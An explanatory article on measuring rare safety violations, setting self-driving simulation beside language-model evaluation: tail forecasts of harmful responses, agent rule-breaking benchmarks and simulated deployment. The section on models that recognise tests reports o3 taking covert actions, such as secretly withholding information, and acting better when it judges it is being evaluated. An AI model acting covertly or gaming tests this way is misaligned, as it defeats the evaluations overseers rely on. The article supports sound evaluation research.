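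For agents that use tools, a program can check some rules directly, such as whether an agent deleted a file without permission. ST-WebAgentBench measures both the share of website tasks that agents complete and the share they complete without breaking a rule. Of all the tasks completed by the three agents in its main evaluation, more than a third involved at least one violation. Tests like this score the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

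The unit of exposure is also less obvious than a mile driven. A tester can count violations per action, per task or per user. The chance of at least one violation rises with the number of actions, as it does with episode length, so a company that reports the rate per action should also report how many actions a task takes, particularly if a newer model attempts longer tasks.

Averages per query are also a problem because users don't all send typical queries. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two models could each receive 1,000 different queries and have the same average elicitation probability, 0.05%, even if one query has a probability of 50% and the rest zero for the first model, while every query has a probability of 0.05% for the second.

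| Measure | One risky query | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per query | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 50% | 39% |
| Share of queries with an elicitation probability above 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Highest elicitation probability | 50% | 0.05% |
| Chance of success for an attacker who tries the worst query ten times | 99.9% | 0.5% |

The models have the same average rate, but an attacker who finds the risky query will almost certainly get a harmful response from the first model. This problem rarely arises in driving, since most drivers aren't trying to cause a crash. A violation rate for a language model therefore needs a description of who wrote the queries, and a rate measured under attack needs a limit on the number of attempts.

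### Forecasting rare outputs

A test might use 1,000 queries, while a popular model receives billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean responses are consistent with a harmful response rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3 million harmful responses per billion queries. Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by measuring elicitation probabilities, the chance that each query produces a harmful response. A query the model refused in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one.

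Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, in the far tail, −log p(n) is a power of n, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which makes this relationship a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

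For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the fraction of queries becomes ten times smaller, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of roughly 1 in 60, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful response.

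The researchers tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

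Some errors were very large, however. The average was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method seems more useful for warning that a problem is likely to appear at scale than for certifying that it won't.

The forecast also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who edits each query after seeing the last response is no longer drawing from that distribution, so the forecast would be of little use for estimating the attacker's chance of success.

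### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that a conversation is a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its measured violation rate will be 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model, partly by reinforcement learning, to reason about written rules against deception. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if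 it described the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. They couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

### Do simulated violation rates predict real ones?

There is little direct evidence that these measures hold up in real driving. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own paired tests of how a car drives in simulation and in reality. Other companies don't publish similar measurements. Even a score that high doesn't validate a simulated crash rate, because serious crashes are so rare that all of them could fall within the remaining 0.3%.

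Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its own system in place of a human driver. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on real roads is consistent with these results, but its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to check the simulations' prediction about deaths.

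Testing a policy in a different simulator from the one it trained in can reveal failures. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies purely by reinforcement learning, with many copies of each policy sharing a simulated Tartu, Estonia. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, where one policy ran red lights far more often than an earlier system, Gigaflow, had.

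The researchers reviewed 110 of these violations. About 84% occurred because the two simulators define the offence differently. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy drove around the stop line using the oncoming lane, a dangerous manoeuvre that the training simulator had never recorded as a violation.

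The same policy also ignored stop signs, and it had received no penalty for doing so in training. Of 117 such violations, 62% happened when it had no other vehicle to deal with, and 14% created a dangerous situation. A single violation rate would weight them all equally.

Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. The policy was driving among copies of itself, in the kind of world it had trained in. Human drivers in the US average one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, but the two figures can't be compared without knowing how Gigaflow would drive among people.

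The best evidence that simulated rates can predict real ones comes from language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. The rate of unwanted behaviour in those responses is the forecast of the new model's rate after release. The study compared forecasts with actual rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecast before seeing the outcome. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

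A correlation that high shows that the method can tell common problems from rare ones, but not that its forecast rates are right, because the correlation would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low. Comparing the method with simpler forecasts is a harder test. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It also beat a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where a comparison was possible. When rates changed less, it beat the previous rate in only 3 of 9 cases and the difficult prompts in 2 of 5.

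Simulation therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a warning is most valuable. Real conversations should also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But people may talk differently to a new model, and conversations that began with its predecessor wouldn't reflect this. Simulation also can't reliably detect very rare behaviours, since a sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no example of something that happens once in a million.
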